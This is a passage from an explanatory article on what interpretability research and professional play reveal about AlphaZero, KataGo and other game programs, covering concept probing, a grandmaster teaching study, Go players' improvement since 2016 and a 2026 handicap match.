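AlphaZero's openings also changed. In ordinary chess, it strongly prefers to answer White's king's pawn opening with the Berlin Defence, a solid line in which White normally castles on move 4. Without castling, that line is unavailable, and AlphaZero spreads its choices over many more replies. The Chigorin Defence is playable in ordinary chess, though slightly inferior, but it seems to lose by force when pawns can move sideways. In a small sample of games at one minute per move, White won every time through a long-term strategic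 advantage.

Most of the variants had no strong players or other programs to compare against, so the researchers couldn't check how well each version of AlphaZero played. They assumed the versions were about equally strong because the rule changes were small.

People decided which rules to try and whether the resulting games were attractive. The team considered only changes that kept the board, the pieces and the starting position the same. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied the games and judged each variant. He sometimes found the patterns in sideways-pawn chess quite "alien" and thought torpedo chess would appeal to players who like tactics. Counting stalemate as a win increased White's advantage and reduced the number of draws in AlphaZero's games, but he thought it changed too little to be worth adopting.

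Kramnik favoured chess without castling because players would have to think for themselves from the first few moves and exposed kings would lead to sharper games. At the first tournament with this rule, in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of the games had a winner. But they were blitz games, and fast games tend to produce fewer draws under any rules.

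## Extracting AlphaZero's chess concepts and teaching them to grandmasters

Sadler and Regan learned about AlphaZero's style by studying its games. Two overlapping teams, mostly from Google DeepMind, examined its neural network instead. The first checked whether the network had learned ideas that chess players already have names for. The second looked for ideas that players didn't know and tried to teach them to four of the world's best grandmasters.

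### Probing for familiar ideas

When AlphaZero's network evaluates a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tried to detect familiar chess ideas in these numbers.

The researchers defined a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. A simple one returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others return a score, such as how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. They took many concepts from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation function and wrote another 116 themselves.

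For each concept, they trained a linear probe, which predicts the concept's value from a weighted sum of one layer's activations $z$:

$$g(z) = w \cdot z + b$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to make the squared error small, with a penalty on the size of the weights that pushes most of them to zero. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts the sum into a probability. AlphaZero's network doesn't change. The team trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others.

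The researchers kept the probe simple because a more powerful one might work out the concept itself from the placement of the pieces, which would reveal nothing about AlphaZero. They also ran the probes on the raw input and on an untrained network. For many concepts the probes scored poorly in both cases, so the trained network must have computed much of what they detected in it.

### When the concepts appeared

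The team repeated this for all 20 blocks of the network and for versions saved at different points in a million training steps. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about step 32,000 and then rose quickly. In versions saved after that, accuracy also rose from one block to the next until about the tenth, then levelled off.

In a second test, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from human concepts alone. Material (the total worth of each side's pieces) and space began to matter after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter after 8,000 and gained most of their weight from 32,000 on. When they used only piece counts, the worth of each piece settled near its textbook value after 128,000 steps.

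Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the paper, compared games between different versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. The 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in all 100 games, and he thought it won because it valued the pieces more accurately. He found the 64,000-step version better at king safety, and the 128,000-step version better still at judging which attacks would succeed. The order in which he saw these skills develop matches the second test, which makes it more likely that the measurements reflect something real about how the program played.

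A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. For example, probes could predict from early layers Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which rates combinations of pieces. But the score had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluation, and by the last block of the network's main body, the probes could no longer predict it.

Probes can also detect only concepts that someone has defined. Their accuracy levels off halfway through the network, so the later blocks must be doing something else, perhaps choosing a move or computing concepts that weren't on the list. The team also split the activations into recurring patterns without using human labels, but couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

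*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drift in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50 to 65% in the deeper layers. The paper describes the deeper representations as "alien", which may be too strong, because a layer near the output can drop information that later layers don't use without containing any new idea.

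### How its openings compared with human history

AlphaZero's choice of first move narrowed as it trained, while people's choices have broadened over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one move:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

White has 20 possible first moves, so an untrained network that treats them all alike has an entropy of $\log_2 20 \approx 4.32$ bits. After a million training steps, the average entropy was 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. In recorded human games from 1400 to 1800, the entropy is only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, it had reached 1.87 bits in top-level play, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves.

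Some of this contrast comes from the data. AlphaZero had to learn to avoid terrible first moves, whereas the players in the old human games already knew to avoid them. The human figures also combine the choices of many players, while each AlphaZero figure describes one network.

The team also measured the disagreement between training runs in the Ruy Lopez (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5), where many experts consider the Berlin Defence, 3...Nf6, and the alternative 3...a6 equally good. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times with different random starting settings, and the networks gave the two replies these probabilities:

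| Training run | 3...Nf6 | 3...a6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Each network strongly prefers one move, but the preferred move differs between networks. So a strong preference in a single AlphaZero network is weak evidence that the move is better than the alternatives. This matters for the grandmaster study because it marked participants' answers against AlphaZero's choices.

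### Finding a concept nobody has named

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that the probes couldn't find. They published the final results in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They define a concept as "a unit of knowledge" and assume that the network stores each concept as a direction in its activations, called a concept vector.

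The researchers began by collecting positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, preferred different moves. That gap is small (the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker), so the disagreements should reflect things AlphaZero learned late in training.

From each position, AlphaZero's tree search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects, either because their value is lower or because they received fewer visits. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ those after $t$ moves of a rejected one. The researchers looked for the vector $v$ that solves

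$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \quad\text{for all } t \le T$$

The L1 norm, $\lVert v\rVert_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$. Minimising it tends to set most entries to exactly zero, which keeps the concept simple. The conditions require the preferred line to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

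The all-zero vector satisfies every condition as printed and has the smallest possible norm, so a working version needs another constraint, such as a minimum gap between the two sides.

Suppose a layer had only three activations and the required gap was 1. The preferred line's activations minus the rejected line's are (2, 1, 0) after one move and (−1, 1, 0.5) after two. The solution is $v = (0, 1, 0)$. The first activation is higher in the preferred line only after the first move, while the second is higher both times, so it alone is enough to tell the lines apart.

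For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They skip pairs of lines with nearly equal values and visits, because AlphaZero's choice between them may be arbitrary. They also add rejected lines that branch off later in the preferred line, which gives the solver more conditions to meet.

Even so, the layer they used most has 16,384 activations, and the lines from one search supply only a limited number of conditions, so many vectors could satisfy them. Some of the vectors the method finds represent ideas people already know, and others fit only the position they came from.

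### Testing whether another network can learn it

The first filter keeps a concept only if a weaker network can learn it from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues find other positions in which the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. They call these positions prototypes and split them randomly into training and test sets.

The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that already plays chess but doesn't seem to use the concept. The researchers pick the latest version whose top move matches the finished AlphaZero's in fewer than 20% of the positions. They train the student to match the teacher's move probabilities on the training prototypes, and measure how often the two agree on separate test prototypes.

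To check whether the student would improve from studying any positions annotated by a much stronger player, the team trained another copy of it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. That copy improved much less than the one trained on prototypes. For some concepts, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes raised the student to a level that AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play to reach.

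The filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, so most of the vectors from the optimisation were not useful lessons.

The students trained on prototypes also got better at choosing moves in random positions, more so than the students trained on random positions. This makes the prototypes good teaching material, but part of what the students learned from them was evidently more general, which complicates the claim that each set teaches one particular concept.

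### Testing whether it is new to people

The second filter compares each concept with positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's own games. The researchers run both sets of positions through AlphaZero's network and extract the main directions in which each set of activations varies. They then try to rebuild the concept vector from the first $k$ directions of each set. The novelty score is

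$$\text{error using human games} - \text{error using AlphaZero's games}$$

where each error is the squared distance between the concept vector and the best reconstruction. A concept passes if the score is positive for every $k$ they test. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had survived the first filter, so out of 1,000 original candidates, about 17 or 18 would pass both.

The second filter may be easier to pass than it sounds. The team found the vectors by analysing positions from AlphaZero's games, so you'd expect those games to describe the vectors better than human games do, even when people already know the idea.

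Schut and colleagues also compared the ranks of the two sets of activations as further evidence that AlphaZero has ideas people lack. If you write the activations for each position as one row of a table, the rank is the number of independent directions needed to rebuild every row. They used 17,184 positions from each source, more than the number of activations in any layer, so that the sample size wouldn't limit the rank.

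| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |
| Largest possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

Layer 19 is the last layer of the network's main body, and layer 23 belongs to the part that chooses moves. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games, a difference of about 5%. In the input, the two sets span almost the same number of directions, with human games slightly ahead, so the researchers conclude that the difference at layer 19 doesn't come from AlphaZero reaching a wider range of positions.

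I don't think that follows. The input mostly records which piece stands on which square, and the same 730 directions can combine into very many positions. Two sets of games could have equal input ranks even if one contained far stranger combinations. The network's later layers could then turn those combinations into extra directions.

The rank also gives the same weight to a direction that hardly affects play as to one that decides games. Both sets of positions pass through AlphaZero's network, so the human figure measures how AlphaZero represents the positions people reach rather than what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in grandmaster games. The higher rank made layers 19 and 23 sensible places to search, but it is weak evidence for new concepts.

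### The study with four grandmasters

The four participants rank in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. Schut and colleagues thank them by name in the preprint: Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Gukesh Dommaraju, who became world champion in 2024. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero closely for two DeepMind papers. The published scores are anonymous, so we can't tell which are his.

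The study had three phases:

1. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The puzzles were prototypes, and the player had to find White's or Black's best continuation.
2. The players saw the same puzzles again, this time with the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred.
3. They solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random. They showed the players AlphaZero's moves but gave no verbal explanations and never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. This resembles ordinary chess training, in which students solve a series of puzzles on one theme. Each player got different concepts, so the study covered 13 in all.

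| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

"Correct" means that the player chose AlphaZero's move. Together, the players went from 13 of 52 correct to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%. (Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 percentage points for player 4, the figure you get by dividing both scores by 16.)

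The grandmasters described AlphaZero's ideas as "clever" and "very nice", and one called a move "something new". Several comments were about how hard the positions were. Even after seeing a solution, one player called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In one of the first-phase puzzles, the grandmaster played 9.Be3 for White, a textbook move that develops a bishop and supports the centre. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5, putting the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal.

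Its main line continues 9...h6 10.Be3. Black's pawn attacks the bishop, which retreats to the square the grandmaster had originally chosen. It's Black's turn in both versions, so the only difference is that the black pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

Black then castles behind that pawn with 10...O-O, and the game opens up after 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4. The knight's move uncovers a bishop's attack on White's queen. White would normally save the queen, but AlphaZero gives it up by taking the knight with 13.hxg4. After 13...Bxd4 14.Bxd4, White has a knight and a bishop, nominally worth 6 points, for a queen worth 9.

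After the queen sacrifice, AlphaZero has no immediate checkmate, and White continues developing pieces. But White's bishop on d4 points down a long diagonal toward Black's king, and Black has traded off the bishop that could have opposed it. Schut and colleagues report that White stands better with Black's pawn on h6, because the pawn's position there leaves the king exposed. The sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

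Strong players already know about queen sacrifices and about using a bishop to provoke a weakening pawn move. It is unusual to provoke the weakness so that a queen sacrifice works several moves later, and for a long-term advantage. The sacrifice is a reason for playing 9.Bg5, but Black can avoid it by not playing 12...Ng4.

Another puzzle for the same concept looks different. AlphaZero plays the quiet queen move 21.Qd2 and, in one line, later pushes the b-pawn in front of its own king, sacrificing the pawn to open the position. The grandmaster missed both ideas in the first phase, but went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on this concept. The researchers concede that the link between the two puzzles isn't obvious. They loosely describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position.

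They also looked for connections between this vector and human-labelled concepts, and found links to space and to recapturing pieces. Those links fit the puzzles, but they would also fit many other chess positions.

### How much the scores can show

The reported statistics overstate the evidence that the grandmasters improved. Schut and colleagues give an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. Any set of results that fits those figures has a standard error of at least about 0.3, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero.

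A cruder check counts only the direction of each change. If every concept that changed were equally likely to go up or down, a split of 8 to 2 or more uneven, in either direction, would occur about 11% of the time. The players probably did improve, but chance is also a plausible explanation. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

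The study also had no control group. The players might have done better in the third phase because they were used to the format, or because the second phase had taught them to distrust the natural move. A player who had just seen a dozen solutions like 9.Bg5 would have good reason to look for an odd move, even without grasping the concept behind them.

The researchers acknowledge this possibility but reply that grandmasters at this level routinely look for non-obvious ideas anyway and are probably less easily influenced this way than weaker players. That's reasonable, but player 1 went from no correct answers to five, so even a world-class player may benefit from a hint about what kind of answer to expect.

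The experiment with the student network included a control, a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the human study had none. A similar control for the human study would show some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions in the second phase, then give everyone the same final puzzles. If both groups improved equally, the specific concepts would not be the cause. The researchers chose to test more concepts instead, because the players had little time and nobody knew beforehand which concepts people could learn.

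Marking answers by agreement with AlphaZero is also a problem because a player who picks a different but equally good move gets no credit. The four training runs in the Ruy Lopez show how arbitrary AlphaZero's preference can be. A higher score could therefore mean that a player had become better at predicting AlphaZero without becoming better at chess. The study did not check whether the players' competition results improved afterwards.

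### Missing concepts or missing calculation?

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, suggests that the grandmasters may have missed these moves because they calculate less well than AlphaZero, not because they lack its concepts. The 9.Bg5 puzzle fits that explanation. A grandmaster who saw the queen sacrifice at move 13 and judged it correctly would understand at once why the pawn belongs on h6, so a few more moves of accurate calculation might have been enough.

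Schut and colleagues say that a program's superhuman ability may come from computing power, from new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, or from knowledge that people don't have. They call the last two "superhuman knowledge." But AlphaZero's answers in the study came from its full tree search, so a player's failure to match them doesn't show which of these was responsible.

The best reply is that the student network learned to choose AlphaZero's moves in positions it hadn't seen, even though the researchers tested it without search. The prototypes must therefore share features that a network can recognise without calculating the continuation. It is less clear whether people can recognise them. The grandmasters were free to calculate in the third phase, so they may have found the right moves by calculating lines they would previously have dismissed.

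The researchers suspect that human players and AlphaZero differ mainly in what they treat as relevant. People learn which ideas belong in which positions, so they may never consider a good one in an unfamiliar setting, while AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. If so, the grandmasters already knew the individual ideas and learned to consider them in more situations. That would be a real gain in knowledge, but a smaller one than learning a wholly new concept.

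### Attempts to build on the study

There doesn't seem to be a published replication of the grandmaster study. The researchers said they could not share AlphaZero's code or the games used in the study because they are proprietary, and they withheld the players' individual answers for privacy. But they published all the prototypes they used, so another group could run the human part of the study with more players and a control.

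In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), other researchers apply related methods to Leela Chess Zero. Like Schut and colleagues, they compare good and poor lines of play. They train a second network to describe Leela's activations using a few features at a time, rather than solving a separate problem for each position, and the training favours features that differ between the two lines. They then interpret these features and sort them into a taxonomy of strategic concepts. Leela is an open program that anyone can download, which makes such findings easier to check, but naming a feature still depends on a person's judgement of what its examples have in common.

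The grandmasters had to learn AlphaZero's concepts without explanations, which language models might eventually supply. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that people may learn faster from superhuman programs now that models can explain their reasoning in English. But a convincing explanation can still leave out what makes a move work. Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions of AlphaZero's concepts may not capture them fully.

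*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way to test such teaching. A model would discuss a chess concept with a player, give examples and set quizzes to find gaps in the player's understanding. The player would then predict whether the concept applies to new positions, and the researchers would compare those predictions with the model's activations. Unlike the grandmaster study, this would test whether the player had learned the concept itself, since calculating a good move wouldn't be enough to pass.

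## What professional players learned from the programs

The four grandmasters in the AlphaZero concept study each worked through two or three dozen puzzles. Professional Go players have been able to train with superhuman programs at home since 2017. Tournament rules forbid using the programs during a game, so the players' game records show how well they play on their own after studying with one.

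### Better moves after 2016

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they had KataGo pick its own best move in the same position and compared the two chances of winning, in percent:

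$$\text{quality} = 100 - (\text{win rate after KataGo's move} - \text{win rate after the player's move})$$

If KataGo's move leaves a 55% chance of winning and the player's move leaves 53%, the player's move scores 98.

The quality of professional Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017. The researchers adjusted for who was playing, so the rise doesn't merely reflect strong young players replacing older ones.

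Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that made its sequence different from every earlier game in the database. This novel move should come later as the database grows, but it came earlier after the programs arrived. TechPlugged's *AlphaGo Spurs Creativity in Human Go Players, Study Shows* reports that 63% of games in 2015 and 88% in 2018 had a previously unseen combination of moves. Those figures must refer to an early stage of the opening, because Shin and colleagues found that 99% of openings are unique by move 21.

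The table shows average quality in percentage points, relative to ordinary moves before the programs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

After the programs appeared, professional players' novel moves improved more than their other moves. Novel moves were still slightly worse on average, but the gap had nearly closed.

Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement. By their definition, only one of the 60 moves they examined in each game is novel. The extra gain of 0.51 points on that move raises the game's average by less than 0.01. If trying new moves made players much better, it must have done so indirectly, perhaps by leading to positions they understood better than their opponents did.

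In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) used Leela Zero to evaluate the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. They compared moves before and after February 2017, when an update made Leela, an earlier program by the same developer, the first public program to outperform the best professionals. Before the update, a professional's average move gave up 2.47 percentage points of winning chance compared with Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards, the average loss was 0.756 points (30.5%) smaller. Each player makes 15 of the 30 moves, so if the losses simply add up, each player lost about 11 points less over the opening.

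The change was gradual. Before the release, move quality improved by 0.007 points per quarter, and afterwards it improved by a further 0.116 points per quarter. Most of the gain came from players making fewer serious errors and from their worst mistake in each game being less severe.

Players of every level improved, and the less skilled improved most. Those younger than 27 in February 2017 gained between 0.20 and 0.27 points more than older players, although the two groups had played about equally well before. Choi and colleagues had no data on who used the programs. Some of the older players surely did, so the difference between the age groups probably understates the effect of training with a program.

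Both studies rate human play by a program's evaluations, so, as in the grandmaster study, a higher score may partly reflect agreement with the program rather than better play. However, Choi and colleagues found that higher move quality was associated with more wins, so at least part of the improvement was probably real.

### Memory or judgement?

A player could score better just by memorising what the programs play. Shin and colleagues tested this in four ways:

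- About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers removed those, the quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016.
- Moves 21 to 50 improved as well, although almost every game has reached a new position by then.
- Players also gave better replies when an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred moves.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, dated just before AlphaGo's victory. The rise in human novelty hardly changed, so players weren't simply repeating those games.

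These results are strong evidence against the simplest kind of copying, in which players play a whole opening from memory. They are weaker evidence against copying in one part of the board. A position can be new by move 21 because its four corners have never occurred together before, even if the players have memorised each corner. Players can also memorise a program's second choice, or its answer to a common mistake, and those moves would pass the first and third tests. The 600,000 moves also make only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, a small sample of what players could have seen at home.

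Choi and colleagues found that agreement with Leela Zero's top choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more among younger players than among older ones. The difference was only 1.8 points for its top five choices. The researchers interpret this as a sign of learning from the program, which is probably right, but memorising the top move would produce the same pattern.

The way players study is better evidence that they learned more than sequences of moves. A program on a home computer shows several candidate moves, the winning chance after each, and the best reply to whatever the player tries instead. Choi and colleagues quote Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked Korean player, who said in 2019 that he studied suggested moves, explored other positions and tried to understand the winning chances. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that observing a program's reasoning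 improved human play, while observing its moves alone may not have helped much.

The data can rule out that players were only reciting memorized moves, but can't show how much of the improvement came from remembered patterns and how much from better judgement. An experiment could separate the two by testing players on middle-game positions with no standard corner sequences, before and after they train with a program.

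### Leaving more of the board unsettled

Style is harder to memorise than a sequence of moves. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another.

They treat stone groups and contested areas as points in a network. To find the links, they place a stone on a random empty point and record how KataGo's forecast of who will own each area changes. After many such trials, the link between areas $i$ and $j$ has the strength

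$$w(i,j) = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\,\left|\overline{\Delta_i\Delta_j}\right|\,\frac{\sqrt{E_iE_j}}{19}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in the forecast for area $i$, and the bar denotes an average over the trials. The exponential makes links weaker as the distance $d_{ij}$ grows, on a scale $L_0$ that shrinks as the board fills up. The $E$ terms depend on a group's liberties or an area's size. The researchers define "tension" as the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, which is high when many areas affect one another strongly.

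Professional Go players have played with more tension since 2016 than they did from 2000 to 2015, and now create almost as much as Leela Zero. General improvement is unlikely to explain the change, because tension falls with skill among amateurs. Beginners create a lot of it through tangled, close-range fights.

The timing doesn't fit the paper's title very well. Tension began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues point out that early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone appeared at about that time, but those programs were far weaker than professionals, who had little reason to imitate them. Tension peaked in 2016–2019. The newer programs may well have sped up a change that was already under way for other reasons.

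*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an experiment that replayed 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Human moves matched the program's choices more and more often over that period. This trend began long before players could consult such a program, and agreement rose steeply from 2017.

Professional players haven't caught up with the programs in handling fights. Cerioli and colleagues found that in balanced games, human error rates climb through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while the engines' rates seem to stay low.

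### Are games becoming more alike?

Many professionals say the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to a program's suggestions. Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in 2021 that the endlessly repeated openings were "very tiring and painful to watch", according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026). Lee Sedol, who retired three years after his match with AlphaGo, complained that Go had become "a mind sport" and that players used to seek something greater.

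Lee Sedol said in 2016 that AlphaGo made him question human creativity but also realise he had to study Go more, as quoted by Shin and colleagues. Scientific American notes that Fan Hui, the first professional to lose to AlphaGo, improved after playing it.

The rate at which a player's moves match a program's is evidence of copying only if it has risen. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports the popular statistic that Shin Jinseo's moves match a program's choices more than 37% of the time. But about 40% of the moves in Shin and colleagues' research data matched KataGo's choice, and most of those games predate AlphaGo. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they may cover different stages of the game.

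*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) tracks how openings changed over time in 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024. Beheim measured the variety of the first two moves by their entropy, expressed as an effective number of equally popular openings. Players have used 256 different two-move openings, but the eight most common account for 90% of the games, and the effective number is 11.1.

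The variety of openings reached its lowest point in 2012, before AlphaGo, and rose moderately after the programs arrived. Openings changed unusually fast from year to year around 2018, then settled again. No new family of openings appeared. Beheim connects the earlier decline with a shift from many small communities of players to a few large ones, where everyone soon hears of the same ideas.

Players also copied authorities before they had programs. In 1996, the great player Go Seigen criticised the eighth move of a popular opening, and professionals soon stopped playing it, although it had a respectable winning record.

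Two moves are too few to show most of what the programs changed, because players usually choose corner sequences, such as the early 3-3 invasion, later. In *The dual edges of AI* (2025), Choi and colleagues compared the first eight moves of nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and found less variety after the programs arrived. Similarly, in Beheim's data, the most popular family of openings, in which both players start on 4-4 points in neighbouring corners, gained many continuations during the internet years and lost some after 2016. Players therefore seem to begin in about as many ways as before but continue in fewer.

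This is compatible with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found, because novelty compares a game with past games, while variety compares it with others of its time. If most players adopt the same few new corner patterns, their games become more alike. Those games also depart sooner from previously recorded games, because the new patterns lead to whole-board positions that nobody has explored.

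The complaint about style is partly about elegance and excitement, which neither measure covers. Beheim points out that the programs' advice does not account for human preferences for these qualities because the programs' only objective is to win. A player who wants to win has good reason to follow that advice, even if the player or spectators would enjoy something else more.

### AlphaZero's influence on chess

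The evidence for chess is thinner. Chess players had been using engines for decades before AlphaZero, so they had already learned some of what they could from strong programs. Choi and colleagues describe an earlier study by Gaessler and Piezunka, which relied on the gap between Western European players, who had chess computers from 1977, and Soviet players, who had them only from 1989. Training with these computers, which were practice partners and not yet superior teachers, helped players who were initially weaker and had few human opponents.

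Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta treated AlphaZero's arrival as a sudden outside shock and looked for its effects on chess. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), they claim the first causal evidence that a program that learned without human knowledge affected how people produce ideas.

Other accounts differ on how large those effects were. Doknjas, in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, thinks the neural-network engines AlphaZero inspired changed opening preparation and middlegame ideas, most visibly among top grandmasters. Beheim cites research by Bilalić and colleagues that found that chess players improved steadily, with no clear disruption from Stockfish or AlphaZero. Both may be right, since players could have adopted some new ideas without an abrupt change in their results or overall choice of openings.

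It is also hard to trace an idea to AlphaZero in particular. Grandmasters couldn't train with the program, so they used Leela Chess Zero or the newer Stockfish instead. A grandmaster who pushes a rook's pawn toward the enemy king may have learned the idea from AlphaZero's games, one of these engines, or Bent Larsen's older games. A convincing test would be to identify specific patterns in AlphaZero's play and check whether they spread first among the players who had studied its games most.

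### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, by then ranked first in the world, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. The match marked ten years since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Shin played Black with two handicap stones, which the broadcast's program estimated gave him a lead of about 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning.

The time limits also favoured him. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game, then overtime at 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that it could examine about 26,000 variations in those 20 seconds.

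| Game | Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 (羊城晚报 gives 299) |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

In game 1, Shin struggled to answer an unfamiliar approach to one of his corners. He later miscalculated in the lower right and lost his whole lead, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. His attempt to surround KataGo's stones in the centre also backfired.

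For game 2, he changed his opening to leave less of the board unsettled. When KataGo invaded a corner at the 3-3 point, he steered the game into a long standard sequence that players had studied since AlphaGo made it popular. After 53 moves and about five minutes, it had settled roughly a quarter of the board.

Shin had planned to avoid fighting, but at move 102 he cut KataGo's large central group in two instead of connecting his own stones. He told reporters that he wouldn't have dared if he had been short of time. His estimated winning chances dipped to 89% during the fighting that followed, but he kept the lead. The game shows both kinds of learning, since he had memorised the corner but had to judge the cut for himself.

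KataGo began game 3 differently, on a 3-4 point. Shin again avoided complicated fights and built territory along the top and right sides. Tiền Phong's *Một 'bước đi thần thánh' vượt xa trí tuệ nhân tạo* places the turning point around move 80, when Shin attacked some White stones and gained a large area stretching from the top into the centre. His estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

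Shin said afterwards that KataGo seemed "too perfect", since it took no desperate risks even when behind. This fits KataGo's design, because its search assumes the opponent will play as KataGo would, and its score term rewards it for losing by less.

The result doesn't mean people have caught up in ordinary play. Starting 18.5 points behind, KataGo gained about 14 points on Shin in game 2 and 7 in game 3, and either gain would have been enough to beat him comfortably in an even game. These figures don't measure the gap exactly, because a player who is ahead may give up points for safety. Before the match, Shin said that beating a program without a handicap was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

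Three games are too few to show that two stones make an even contest. If Shin's true chance were 30% in each game, he would win at least two of three about 22% of the time. While practicing, he had never beaten a program of similar strength with two stones, and after the match he said he couldn't be confident of doing so consistently. KataGo would presumably have been harder to beat with more time per move. But some analysts had suggested that a human might need six stones, and the result makes that look far too pessimistic for a player of Shin's strength.

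Park Jungsang, a professional who commentated on the match, credited the result to ten years of training with programs and thought that without it, winning would have been difficult even with three stones. Nobody can test that directly, but it fits the measured improvement in professional play. Shin won through territory and fighting, without using the trick that has let amateurs beat KataGo on even terms.

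## How weak opponents beat KataGo

Shin Jinseo took two handicap stones in his 2026 match against KataGo. By 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, had beaten a top KataGo bot after giving it nine handicap stones. He learned how from the games of another program, which Wang and colleagues had trained only to beat KataGo. That program, the adversary, plays Go about as well as a beginner.

### Training an opponent for one program

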